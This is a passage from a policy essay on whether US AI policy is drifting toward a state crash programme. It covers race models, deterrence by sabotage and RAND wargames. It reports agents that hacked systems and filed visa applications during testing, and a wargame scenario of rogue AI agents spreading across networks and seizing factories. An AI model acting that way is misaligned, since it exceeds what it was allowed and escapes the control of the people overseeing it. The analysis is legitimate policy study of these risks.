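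The members adopted a charter at their first meeting, on 15 October. As Hindustan Times describes it, they are to study dangers to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, along with biological threats. They will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking by their systems, and attempts to get around safeguards. They must report to Trump within 120 days, by mid-February 2027. The report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

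These accounts of the charter contain no instruction to build a model. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* lists committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. That looks more like a plan for a regulator than for a laboratory, although so far the body can only make recommendations.

Clayton has argued publicly both that the United States needs to lead in AI and that developers are responsible for what their systems do. His reason for leading leaves little room for slowing down: "The risk of not being first is high." He told CNBC that the country needed to stay ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. But he treated the incident in MeriTalk's "cop on the beat" story as a matter of companies answering for their products. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete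 visa applications on the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said officials immediately told the company to help those affected repair their systems, and that a developer is responsible if its product hacks someone. Stan quotes a blunter warning to the laboratories: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

An official can hold both positions if they believe that better-behaved AI will win, but the two conflict when a company must stop work to make its AI behave. Clayton has said the government wants to know about each step without "holding people back", so he seems likely to favour speed in that case.

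Fear of spies is pushing the government closer to the companies. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding a recorder in a conference room where executives discussed research and dealings with the government. Clayton cited the case as a sign of how far people would go to take away America's lead, though he did not say a foreign state was behind it. A few such cases could lead to mandatory staff vetting, which would be sensible protection but would also give the government a say in who may work on AI.

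Democrats, who have complained that a task force is no substitute for enforceable rules, will soon have more power to write them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Wiblin expects progress mainly on measures that both parties like, such as protecting model weights and requiring companies to report incidents. He advocates regulation and may be too hopeful. But the Commission's programme needed funding from Congress, and the new Congress seems more likely to regulate AI companies than to fund a race.

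### Talking to China

Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News reported. The US government also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The Chinese government called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

This is more than critics of national securitisation would have predicted from the language on both sides, but neither government promised to build less. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept adding missiles for two decades. A channel for incidents needs little trust, and it would help if an escaped AI agent reached computers in the other country and looked like a deliberate attack. It would also give officials a place to propose limits later, if either side wanted them.

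### What China's government is doing

In 2017 China's State Council publicly set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in 2025 it told ministries and provinces to spread AI through industry, science and public services. State funds invest in chips and AI companies. According to 观察者网's summary, the Commission's August report describes data exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing where companies list their private data for sale, and an effort to collect data from factories and robots that isn't available on the internet. This effort suggests that the government expects AI to be useful in many industries, rather than concentrating everything on one system.

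Claims about China's military and strategic aims are less certain, because most come from American officials who want tougher policies. The Commission reports that the Chinese army is actively seeking Nvidia's best chips, and that Chinese chipmakers still lag and the gap in computing power remains significant, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee describes China's free open-weight models as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. State support for Chinese AI developers is plausible and partly documented, but it is harder to establish that a single strategy lies behind all their releases, since a company that trails its rivals has its own reasons to give models away.

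No one has published good evidence of a Chinese crash programme for AGI. In 2024 the chip analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Hyperdimensional, said China could put a million chips in one data centre within months but had not tried to centralise them. The Commission would have had strong reason to publish evidence of such a programme in 2024 if it had any that it could declassify. A secret project would be hard for outsiders to detect, though, and direct contact with China is poor. In July 2026 Kuiken led the Commission's first delegation there in seven years and complained that many of the meetings he had sought did not take place.

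A reasonable summary is that China has a broad, well-funded industrial policy for AI, that its army wants the technology, and that a sprint to AGI is possible but unproven. That uncertainty will frighten American officials who plan for the worst. Their own statements add to the uncertainty in China, where the press reports them. Chinese officials who read that Congress's advisers want to race to AGI have a reason to start racing, even if they were not doing so before.

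### Which features are present

| Feature of the Manhattan Project | Nearest American equivalent, December 2026 | What is missing | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state sets the goal and gives orders | Hegseth's threats to Anthropic; the problems chosen for the Genesis Mission | Any official who decides what the leading companies train | Absent |
| The state concentrates money and people | Hundreds of billions of dollars in private data centres | Public funding on that scale, or any pooling of rivals' chips and staff | Present in the industry, absent in the government |
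| Secrecy | Classified annexes, an unpublished testing framework, models on military networks | A secret main effort; the companies sell their best models or announce them | Slight, and growing |
| A deadline set by fear of a rival | Speeches by Trump, Clayton and Wright | A date by which the state must have AGI | Fear present, deadline absent |

Government involvement in AI can range from voluntary testing to a single state project. The United States has so far reached testing and contracts. It may introduce mandatory rules on incidents and security in 2027, but the government has not begun to supervise AI development.

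Aschenbrenner's prediction of a takeover by 2027 or 2028 could still come true. A programme of covert support for private companies, as Levin and Maas imagined, could also be further along than outsiders can see. It would probably leave traces, such as leading researchers who stop publishing, a company that no longer sells its best model, or more chip deliveries than ordinary customers account for. In 2026 companies did hold back some of their strongest systems. The safety or security reasons they gave were believable after the break-ins, but a government hiding a programme could give the same reasons.

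### What best explains the movement

Rivalry with China accounts well for what officials say, but less well for what they do. It was the Commission's whole case, it recurs throughout the Genesis order and the June memorandum, and Clayton still puts it first. But a government driven by fear of China would not have approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to Chinese customers or thrown out Anthropic over contract terms.

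The companies' interests better explain these choices and the policy as a whole. AI companies want land, power, permits, government customers and weak regulation, and they have got a good deal of each. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China. None of the companies wants to be taken over by the state, and none has been. They also invoke rivalry with China when they ask the government for help. In November 2024 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned a Washington audience of a "compute gap" with China, a phrase that recalls the "missile gap" of the Cold War. An official who repeats such a warning may sincerely believe it, so it is hard to separate the effect of lobbying from that of fear of China.

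The break-ins of 2026 explain the Super Intelligence Force better than lobbying does, because companies had little reason to want new legal duties to report incidents. The break-ins embarrassed the government, and the visa applications reached one of its own websites.

Safety outreach explains little of this movement because it has mainly influenced testing. Its advocates are still asking officials to oversee AI rather than build it. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures would let officials see whether AI was beginning to improve itself. They would also be very useful to an official who later wanted to run a crash programme, because they would show which company was ahead and why.

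## Strategic models: would a crash programme make AI safer or more dangerous?

No country has run a crash programme to build superintelligence, so the evidence about the effects of one consists of arguments and a few simple mathematical models. This evidence matters because outreach could make a state project more likely, which is a reason against outreach only if that project would be worse than the private competition already under way.

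### Aschenbrenner's case for a state project

Aschenbrenner starts with the military value of a lead. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the two armies were similar in size but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to fit a century of military research into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. The leading country might even find a rival's submarines and missile launchers and destroy its nuclear weapons before it could fire them.

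Aschenbrenner wants the state in charge in large part because such a lead could be stolen. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of the essay, he cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably steal a company's model weights if it made them its top priority, even if the company did everything it could to protect them. The expert thought that only something close to a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10%. A government can vet staff, jail people who leak, put guards around data centres and call on the National Security Agency. Aschenbrenner worries as much about the theft of research methods, which he thinks could soon give whoever has them the equivalent of 10 to 100 times more computing power.

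He also explains why companies underinvest in security. A company that slows its research by 10% to protect its secrets loses ground to its competitors. If every American company did so, the country would keep its lead and 90% of its speed. This is a real collective action problem, but the government could solve it by imposing the same security rules on every company, without running the research itself.

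His argument about safety depends on how large a lead the United States has. American developers would have no time to pause if they were only two months ahead of China. With a two-year lead, they could delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power to alignment research. He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful" because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. The arms control of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more would have gained little. An agreement to build no superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, because the first to cheat could dominate everyone else. He therefore wants the United States to get far ahead first, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

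The last part of the case is about who should be in command. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner writes that an AI company's chief executive could end up able to overthrow the government. He says that special arrangements for governing AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them, while courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. He thinks the leading companies might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture that works for the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, though he doesn't expect literal nationalisation. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would know about the project, unlike in the 1940s, and the Senate would confirm its senior officials. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks (2025), likewise argues that the country should treat AI laboratories as strategic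 national assets, because transparency alone cannot deal with the danger.

Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent. He says his main claim is that one is coming whether or not it is good, and that it should therefore start early. Dubach found that by May 2026 there had been no merger, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no coalition of democracies. This weakens the claim of inevitability, on which the argument for starting early depends. It doesn't affect the comparison between a state project and private companies, though. Anyone who rejects a state project still has to explain how several competing companies would all slow down at the dangerous moment.

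### Conditions for a safer project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out what a state project would need if a government decided to run one, but takes no position on whether it should. She notes that the Defense Production Act might let a president take so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a leading model, although lawyers dispute this.

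She wants the project's leaders to keep asking how hard alignment is, to stay willing to abandon the race, and to plan from the start for what happens after they succeed. Her seven safety features are meant to make this possible:

- Staff report dangerous abilities quickly, and have a protected way to dissent.
- Leaders agree in advance on thresholds at which work stops, and technical staff can call an emergency pause.
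- A board of technical experts has legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse each new model.
- Auditors and a separate risk team check the people who manage the risks.
- A geopolitics division follows rivals' progress and prepares for crises such as stolen weights or a threatened attack.
- Another group develops ways to verify a future treaty.
- The board limits how much research the project can hand over to AI systems.

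The first feature has a precedent in CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. Within a year, it had cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse would use a similar system when a model shows an unexpected ability. She would also require reports at regular intervals and after each set increase in computing power. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

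The problem on the original Manhattan Project was that nobody had the authority to make General Groves pass Szilard's petition on to Truman, not that reporting was slow. The board is therefore the most important feature and the one a government in a hurry would be least likely to accept. It would have to be able to stop work even while the geopolitics division reported that China was catching up. A proposal for a state project that gives nobody outside the chain of command the power to halt it lacks the main thing that could make it safer than private competition.

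### Whether it could keep its secrets

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) examines what the highest of RAND's five security levels would require. The attackers would be organisations with more than a thousand people and years to work. They could hack the network, recruit staff, tamper with hardware before delivery and learn about a model from a building's power use, all at once. To keep them out, the project would need sealed data centres with no outside connection and would have to check every component.

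People are harder to secure. By one count, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, and a thorough background check can take months or years. Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that if the government sent engineers to rural North Dakota, they would work for a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, answered that most researchers don't need direct access to a full model's weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups.

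Using the model creates another way for it to leak. Nevo said there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ensuring that nobody can extract sensitive information, including the weights. A rival can also train a copy on the model's answers. A state project could avoid this by not selling its best model, but then taxpayers would have to replace the revenue that now helps to pay for AI development.

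The government would probably protect model weights better than companies do today. But it has had serious breaches too. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million American security clearance files. The online essay *Implications of the AI Security Gap* also predicts that security good enough to stop a state would greatly slow safety and capability research, which would shrink the lead it was meant to protect.

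Research methods are even harder to guard, because a researcher can explain the key ideas in a conversation. Ord's range of two months to two years for such a leak spans the gap between the lead Aschenbrenner considers useless and the one he considers comfortable. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom he quotes, assumes China already makes nightly downloads of everything the companies have. If so, a state project would begin with hardly any secret lead to protect.

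### The Manhattan Trap

Perfect secrecy would cause a different problem. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals will keep pace with an American project if they can steal from it, and may attack it if they can't. This is part of a larger argument that the assumptions of people who favour racing, if accepted, are reasons not to race.

They grant two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage. To be decisive, the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, since rivals could match or interfere with a gradual one, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments act rationally, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence would mean. A government that didn't understand this would have no reason to race.

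The first danger is war. If an American project would soon leave China defenceless, China has reason to stop it before it succeeds, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways this might be avoided, and think each fails. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but its data centres, power use and missing researchers would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

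The temptation to attack may be weaker than these models imply. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites before its first bomb test in 1964 and decided against it. The Soviet Union didn't attack Los Alamos, and the United States didn't attack the Soviet bomb programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Governments have usually chosen to live with a dangerous rival rather than start a war with a powerful one. A defender of *The Manhattan Trap* can reply that none of those weapons would have left the other side permanently helpless, whereas the argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would.

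Loss of control is the second danger. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely it is, but they argue that if AI can give a state a decisive advantage, loss of control is both worse and more probable. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it. And a lead is most likely to become decisive if AI improves extremely fast, which leaves little time to test methods of control. Aschenbrenner accepts most of this and proposes a longer lead as the remedy. The two sides disagree about whether a government could get such a lead and whether it would use it to work on safety. The Minuteman build-up continued after American officials knew they were ahead, which suggests a government might not use its lead that way.

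Even a controlled superintelligence could end American democracy, because the few people in charge of it could overpower everyone else in the country. Aschenbrenner makes the same point about chief executives, but he trusts constitutional restraints on officials more. Those restraints do have a far better record than company boards, though they work partly because a president needs many soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and they can refuse. An obedient AI system would make those people less necessary, whoever commanded it. A race would also favour secrecy and speed over public debate about who should control the AI.

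The simplest objection to these arguments is that superintelligence would not be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If he is right, an American crash programme would give China less reason to attack, but the United States could also survive losing the race, so there would be little case for the programme. Governments that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still be quick to attack in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues also point out that nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, so each side could enter a confrontation believing it was stronger.

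### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Many people who favour racing believe it is unavoidable even if it is dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes this view, which it presents as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other is racing.

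Higher numbers in their game mean better outcomes. Their printed table doesn't label whose payoff comes first, so the version below uses the order their argument requires.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **The US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma only mutual racing is.

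American officials would not know whether China would hold back, so they would have to weigh the odds. Let *p* be the chance that it does. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. On these numbers, holding back is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above one ninth, or about 11%. This low threshold is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspection could be far from perfect and still work.

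The result is sensitive to the numbers, which they chose only to illustrate the structure. The other rows here change one payoff at a time.

| Payoffs | How likely Chinese restraint must be |
|---|---|
| As Katzke and Futerman give them | Above 11% |
| Winning alone is worth 9 instead of 2 | Above 50% |
| Holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0 | Above 58% |
| Winning alone is worth 12 instead of 2 | No chance is high enough |

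Only the last row is a prisoner's dilemma. The type of game depends on whether a government would rather win alone than have nobody build superintelligence, and so on how dangerous it thinks winning would be. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safe victory is worth 15, a disaster is worth 0, and the winner has an 80% chance of avoiding each of the three dangers. Racing alone is then worth 15 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 7.7, and the game is a trust dilemma. If the chance of avoiding each danger is 95%, racing alone is worth about 12.9, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. An official and a critic who accept the same logic can therefore disagree about what to do because one is more worried about control.

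Katzke and Futerman go further at one point and write that any "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political collapse would make both countries prefer not to build superintelligence. Their own example shows otherwise. They imagine American officials who see a 10% chance of losing control of their system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. Officials who regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction would go ahead, since that is the smaller risk. An agreement would have to bring the Chinese risk below 10% to change their minds.

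Whether China holds back also depends on what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a government that treats the likelihood of China racing as fixed will overestimate what it gains by racing. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, an American crash programme might push China into making that its goal.

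Verification has probably become harder since *The Manhattan Trap* appeared. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres, though they warned that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Companies now build enormous data centres to serve paying customers, so an inspector would have to distinguish that use from a superintelligence project.

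### Why knowing the score can make a race worse

Developers can also race to different degrees, skipping some safety work but not all of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how much they choose to skip.

Each team in the model has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. It chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. When µ is high, skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners does. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success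 is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then calculated the levels of safety the teams would settle on, where no team could gain by changing only its own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams at an enmity of 1.

| Maximum skill (µ) | Nobody knows how skilled any team is | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
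| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The middle row shows why ignorance helps. When neither team knows who is ahead, each expects to win half the time. If a completely safe team gives up one point of safety, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but it also adds a full point of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The two effects cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut corners.

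Suppose the teams know the gap between them, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader keeps its safety above 0.3, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own precautions and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3 and accepts a 70% risk of disaster. It can be completely safe only if its lead is at least 1, and when µ is 2, the lead is smaller than that three times out of four.

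This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a long lead is safe and a short one dangerous, as well as his view on merging companies. With µ at 2, skills public and full enmity, the risk is 67% for five teams and 42% for two. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

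But a merger in the name of beating China would probably increase enmity while reducing the number of teams. In the same setting, five teams at an enmity of 0.5 face a 45% risk, only slightly more than the risk for two teams at an enmity of 1. So if turning a commercial contest into a national one doubled enmity, nearly all the benefit of merging would disappear. This is only a rough guide, because the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity.

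As an exception to the rule about information, teams that know everyone's skill can be safer than teams that know only their own when enmity is low and skill matters little. Not knowing anyone's skill is still always safest. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### What to tell officials about who is ahead

Advocates often use a rival's progress to get an official's attention. The model suggests that the most attention-grabbing message, that the race is neck and neck, is also the most dangerous. A briefing that shows a long lead should do less harm, provided officials use the lead for safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested people in a two-player race of uncertain length, reports that falling behind led players to develop AI less safely.

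Keeping officials ignorant isn't a good answer, though. Intelligence agencies will estimate China's progress whether or not advocates do, and the missile gap shows that they can overestimate a rival when they have little evidence. The model assumes that teams learn the truth about each other, so it doesn't cover the case in which one side wrongly believes it is behind.

Hidden progress can also make restraint harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold. The firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when they can't see each other's capabilities. The difference from the 2013 result makes sense because Armstrong's teams choose only once and can't make agreements, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much safety to give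 up. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that the other is still holding back.

Officials who might negotiate need to know whether a rival is racing to build superintelligence and whether it would keep an agreement, more than they need a ranking of the best models. The two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a photograph of a new data centre is evidence for both, but advocates can still choose which to lead with in a briefing. The briefing should also give the range of uncertainty, since officials who are given a single date for when China will catch up may plan for that date.

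### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI as a matter of national security but opposes a crash programme. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI. They argue that an AI Manhattan Project would be impossible to hide and would provoke the attacks it was supposed to make unnecessary.

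Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose relying instead on a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government that sees a rival about to gain control of superintelligence expects to be at the rival's mercy. If it sees the rival about to lose control, it expects to suffer along with everyone else. Either way, it has reason to interfere. It could start by spying, then corrupt a training run through an insider or a cyberattack, then disable a power station, and at worst fire missiles at a data centre. Each government knows that the others can do this, so none makes an open bid for dominance. The three authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are large and fragile.

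Katzke and Futerman also describe this threat of attack as a reason not to race, but they want to replace the threat with a verified agreement. Under MAIM, the threat is the main safeguard, at least until something better exists. States would keep competing in chips and military AI, but would cooperate to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists.

The idea depends on governments being able to see one another's progress. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think this is probably possible while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Satellites can't show what a data centre is running, so they might miss the decisive step if it is an improvement in software. A defender can answer that spies are well placed to notice such a step, since thousands of people work at AI companies, and that nuclear powers have also lived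 with unclear red lines. Both points have some force, but nuclear deterrence mostly involves punishing attacks that everyone can see, whereas here a government would have to act on a guess about what a rival would have next year.

Sabotage might also achieve too little. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer can keep copies of a half-trained model in several places and resume training from the latest one. Supporters of MAIM can reply that the saboteur only needs to cause delay, and can attack again. That is reasonable if AI develops over years, but if an intelligence explosion took a few months, a saboteur who missed one warning could be too late to stop it.

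Good security makes it harder for rival states to disrupt an AI company's work. Barnett and Scher observe that companies would need to be secure enough to keep terrorists out, but open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt them. The outreach that has gone furthest asks officials to protect model weights from the most capable states, which makes that balance harder to strike. Missiles and attacks on the power supply would still work against a company with perfect computer security, but they are much more likely than cyberattacks to start a war.

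The objection with the most at stake is that MAIM could lead to escalation. A government might mistake an accident for sabotage, or respond to a cyberattack with something worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance, develop precise cyberattacks so they don't have to use missiles, build data centres far from cities, and let one another inspect important sites. These measures would help, inspection probably most of all, but governments that trusted each other enough to allow inspection would already have much of the trust needed for the kind of treaty that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

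Advocates can use MAIM to persuade even officials who don't care about humanity in general, because it implies that a crash programme would make their own country a target. But it also gives officials a reason to prepare attacks on Chinese data centres, and Chinese officials who discovered the preparations might decide to develop AI faster.

### A US national project compared with the alternatives

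Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. They compare a US national project with three other futures. In the first, governments build an "off switch" (the laws and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere) and eventually use it. The second, "light-touch", resembles the present. The third is a world of mutual sabotage much like MAIM.

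| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgements, and they think near-term superintelligence would by default escape its builders' control. A reader more hopeful about alignment would lower several of the ratings. Still, it is striking that such firm opponents of a national project rate its risk of loss of control no higher than that of the present course. They think it would reduce misuse, because fewer people would have the technology, but increase the danger of war and tyranny. The harm in the break-even calculation is therefore smaller than a comparison with a global halt would suggest.

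They say a national project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid building a system that escapes control, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a seizure of power at home. Several of these goals conflict. A project that pauses for safety gives up some of its lead, and one that prepares to use a decisive advantage makes war more likely.

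They don't conclude that advocates should avoid security officials. They wrote their agenda of about 400 research questions partly for the US national security community, and they urge it to act quickly to prepare for a halt. They also ask how the people running a national project could recognise that it had become too dangerous and change course. Like Hastings-Woodhouse, they think some people should prepare for a state project without promoting one. But officials who read a careful plan for making such a project safer may become more willing to start it.

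### Assumptions on which the models disagree

Much of the argument depends on how large and sudden the advantage from superintelligence would be. Aschenbrenner believes it could be decisive within months, and Katzke and Futerman grant this and use it to argue against him. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, states have much less reason to race.

The three plans also make different assumptions about what governments can hide. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a project that China can't steal from. A treaty and MAIM both need projects that rivals can see into, so better secrecy strengthens his plan and weakens the other two.

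Aschenbrenner and the 2013 model both assume that a leader with time to spare will use it for safety. The history of the missile gap suggests that the leader may keep racing instead. Hastings-Woodhouse's board is meant to legally require the leader to use that time for safety.

Governments' preferences are also disputed. Governments face a trust dilemma if each would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it first, and a prisoner's dilemma if each would rather build it first. China's preferences matter as much as America's, and outsiders know less about them.

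Finally, the models differ widely on how long alignment research would take. Aschenbrenner's example of using a lead is a six-month delay, but Barnett and Scher think the necessary research could take decades. A two-year lead might be enough if the research takes months, but no country could hope to win a long enough lead if it takes decades.

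## Simulations, framing experiments and polls

Strategic models rely on assumptions about what governments want. Researchers can also have people play officials and observe what they choose, or describe AI differently to different people and compare their answers. Outreach consists largely of describing a danger, so it matters whether the description changes what listeners want to do.

### Players who start in a race

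Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a loose role-playing exercise and became a structured tabletop game a year later. Players run states such as the United States and China, or companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. The facilitators ran 43 games over about four years, ending in July 2024. An independent interviewer then asked the three lead facilitators what they had seen.

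The facilitators described races that destabilised the simulated world, and said that theft and hacking strongly affected who came out ahead. Players reached international agreements but often struggled to keep them. Because this account rests on the facilitators' impressions, it is better evidence that both racing and cooperation happen than of how often each does. The rules also put everyone in a race from the start, so the games can show how hard it is to leave a race but not whether officials would have entered one.

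### When the attacker is an AI

RAND's exercises involve people closer to the intended audience for outreach. By late 2025 RAND had simulated nine different crises a total of 52 times, according to Girven, a member of the team. He counts more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour session. He says the exercises are meant to improve preparedness, not to predict what will happen.

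*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these sessions, held in 2025. The players acted as the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council. In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computers worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

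The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. In all four sessions, players wished the two governments already had a private channel for discussing rogue AI.

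This exercise is the best evidence that describing the technology as the threat leads security-minded people to cooperate with a rival. The same players, responding to the same deaths, moved from considering war with China to wanting its help. But the second half of the exercise changed the situation as well as the culprit. The AI was by then attacking everyone, so China plainly had the same interest as the United States. An advocate who warns about a future loss of control can't offer an official that certainty.

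Cooperation with China also didn't mean restraint in building AI. Players wanted weapons to use against the agents, ranging from ways to cut off one infected data centre to electromagnetic pulses. They still wanted ways to deter hostile states from exploiting the crisis. In every session some players argued that the country would need AI to defend its networks, and they wanted a plan for continuing AI research during an attack. Smith and colleagues list 12 capabilities and plans that players asked for, none of which is a limit on training new models.

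The real break-ins of 2026 had a similar result. The American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, while American security officials continued to oppose slowing down. That may be a coincidence, since both governments had other reasons to talk.

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and the rest were mostly analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Eleven of the officials played in a session of their own, and the wish for a channel to China came up there too, so it wasn't only an analysts' idea. However, some of the exercises' funding came from donors who worry about advanced AI, and the designers deliberately emphasised loss of control. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, but the design of a scenario can still favour some conclusions.

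### When the rival is building AGI

RAND has also simulated something close to a Chinese AI Manhattan Project. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions in which players learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI already, and asked the government for direct support.

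Players often recommended investing capital in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw ways to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. A government starting a crash programme would probably take all of these measures, though none of them amounts to such a programme.

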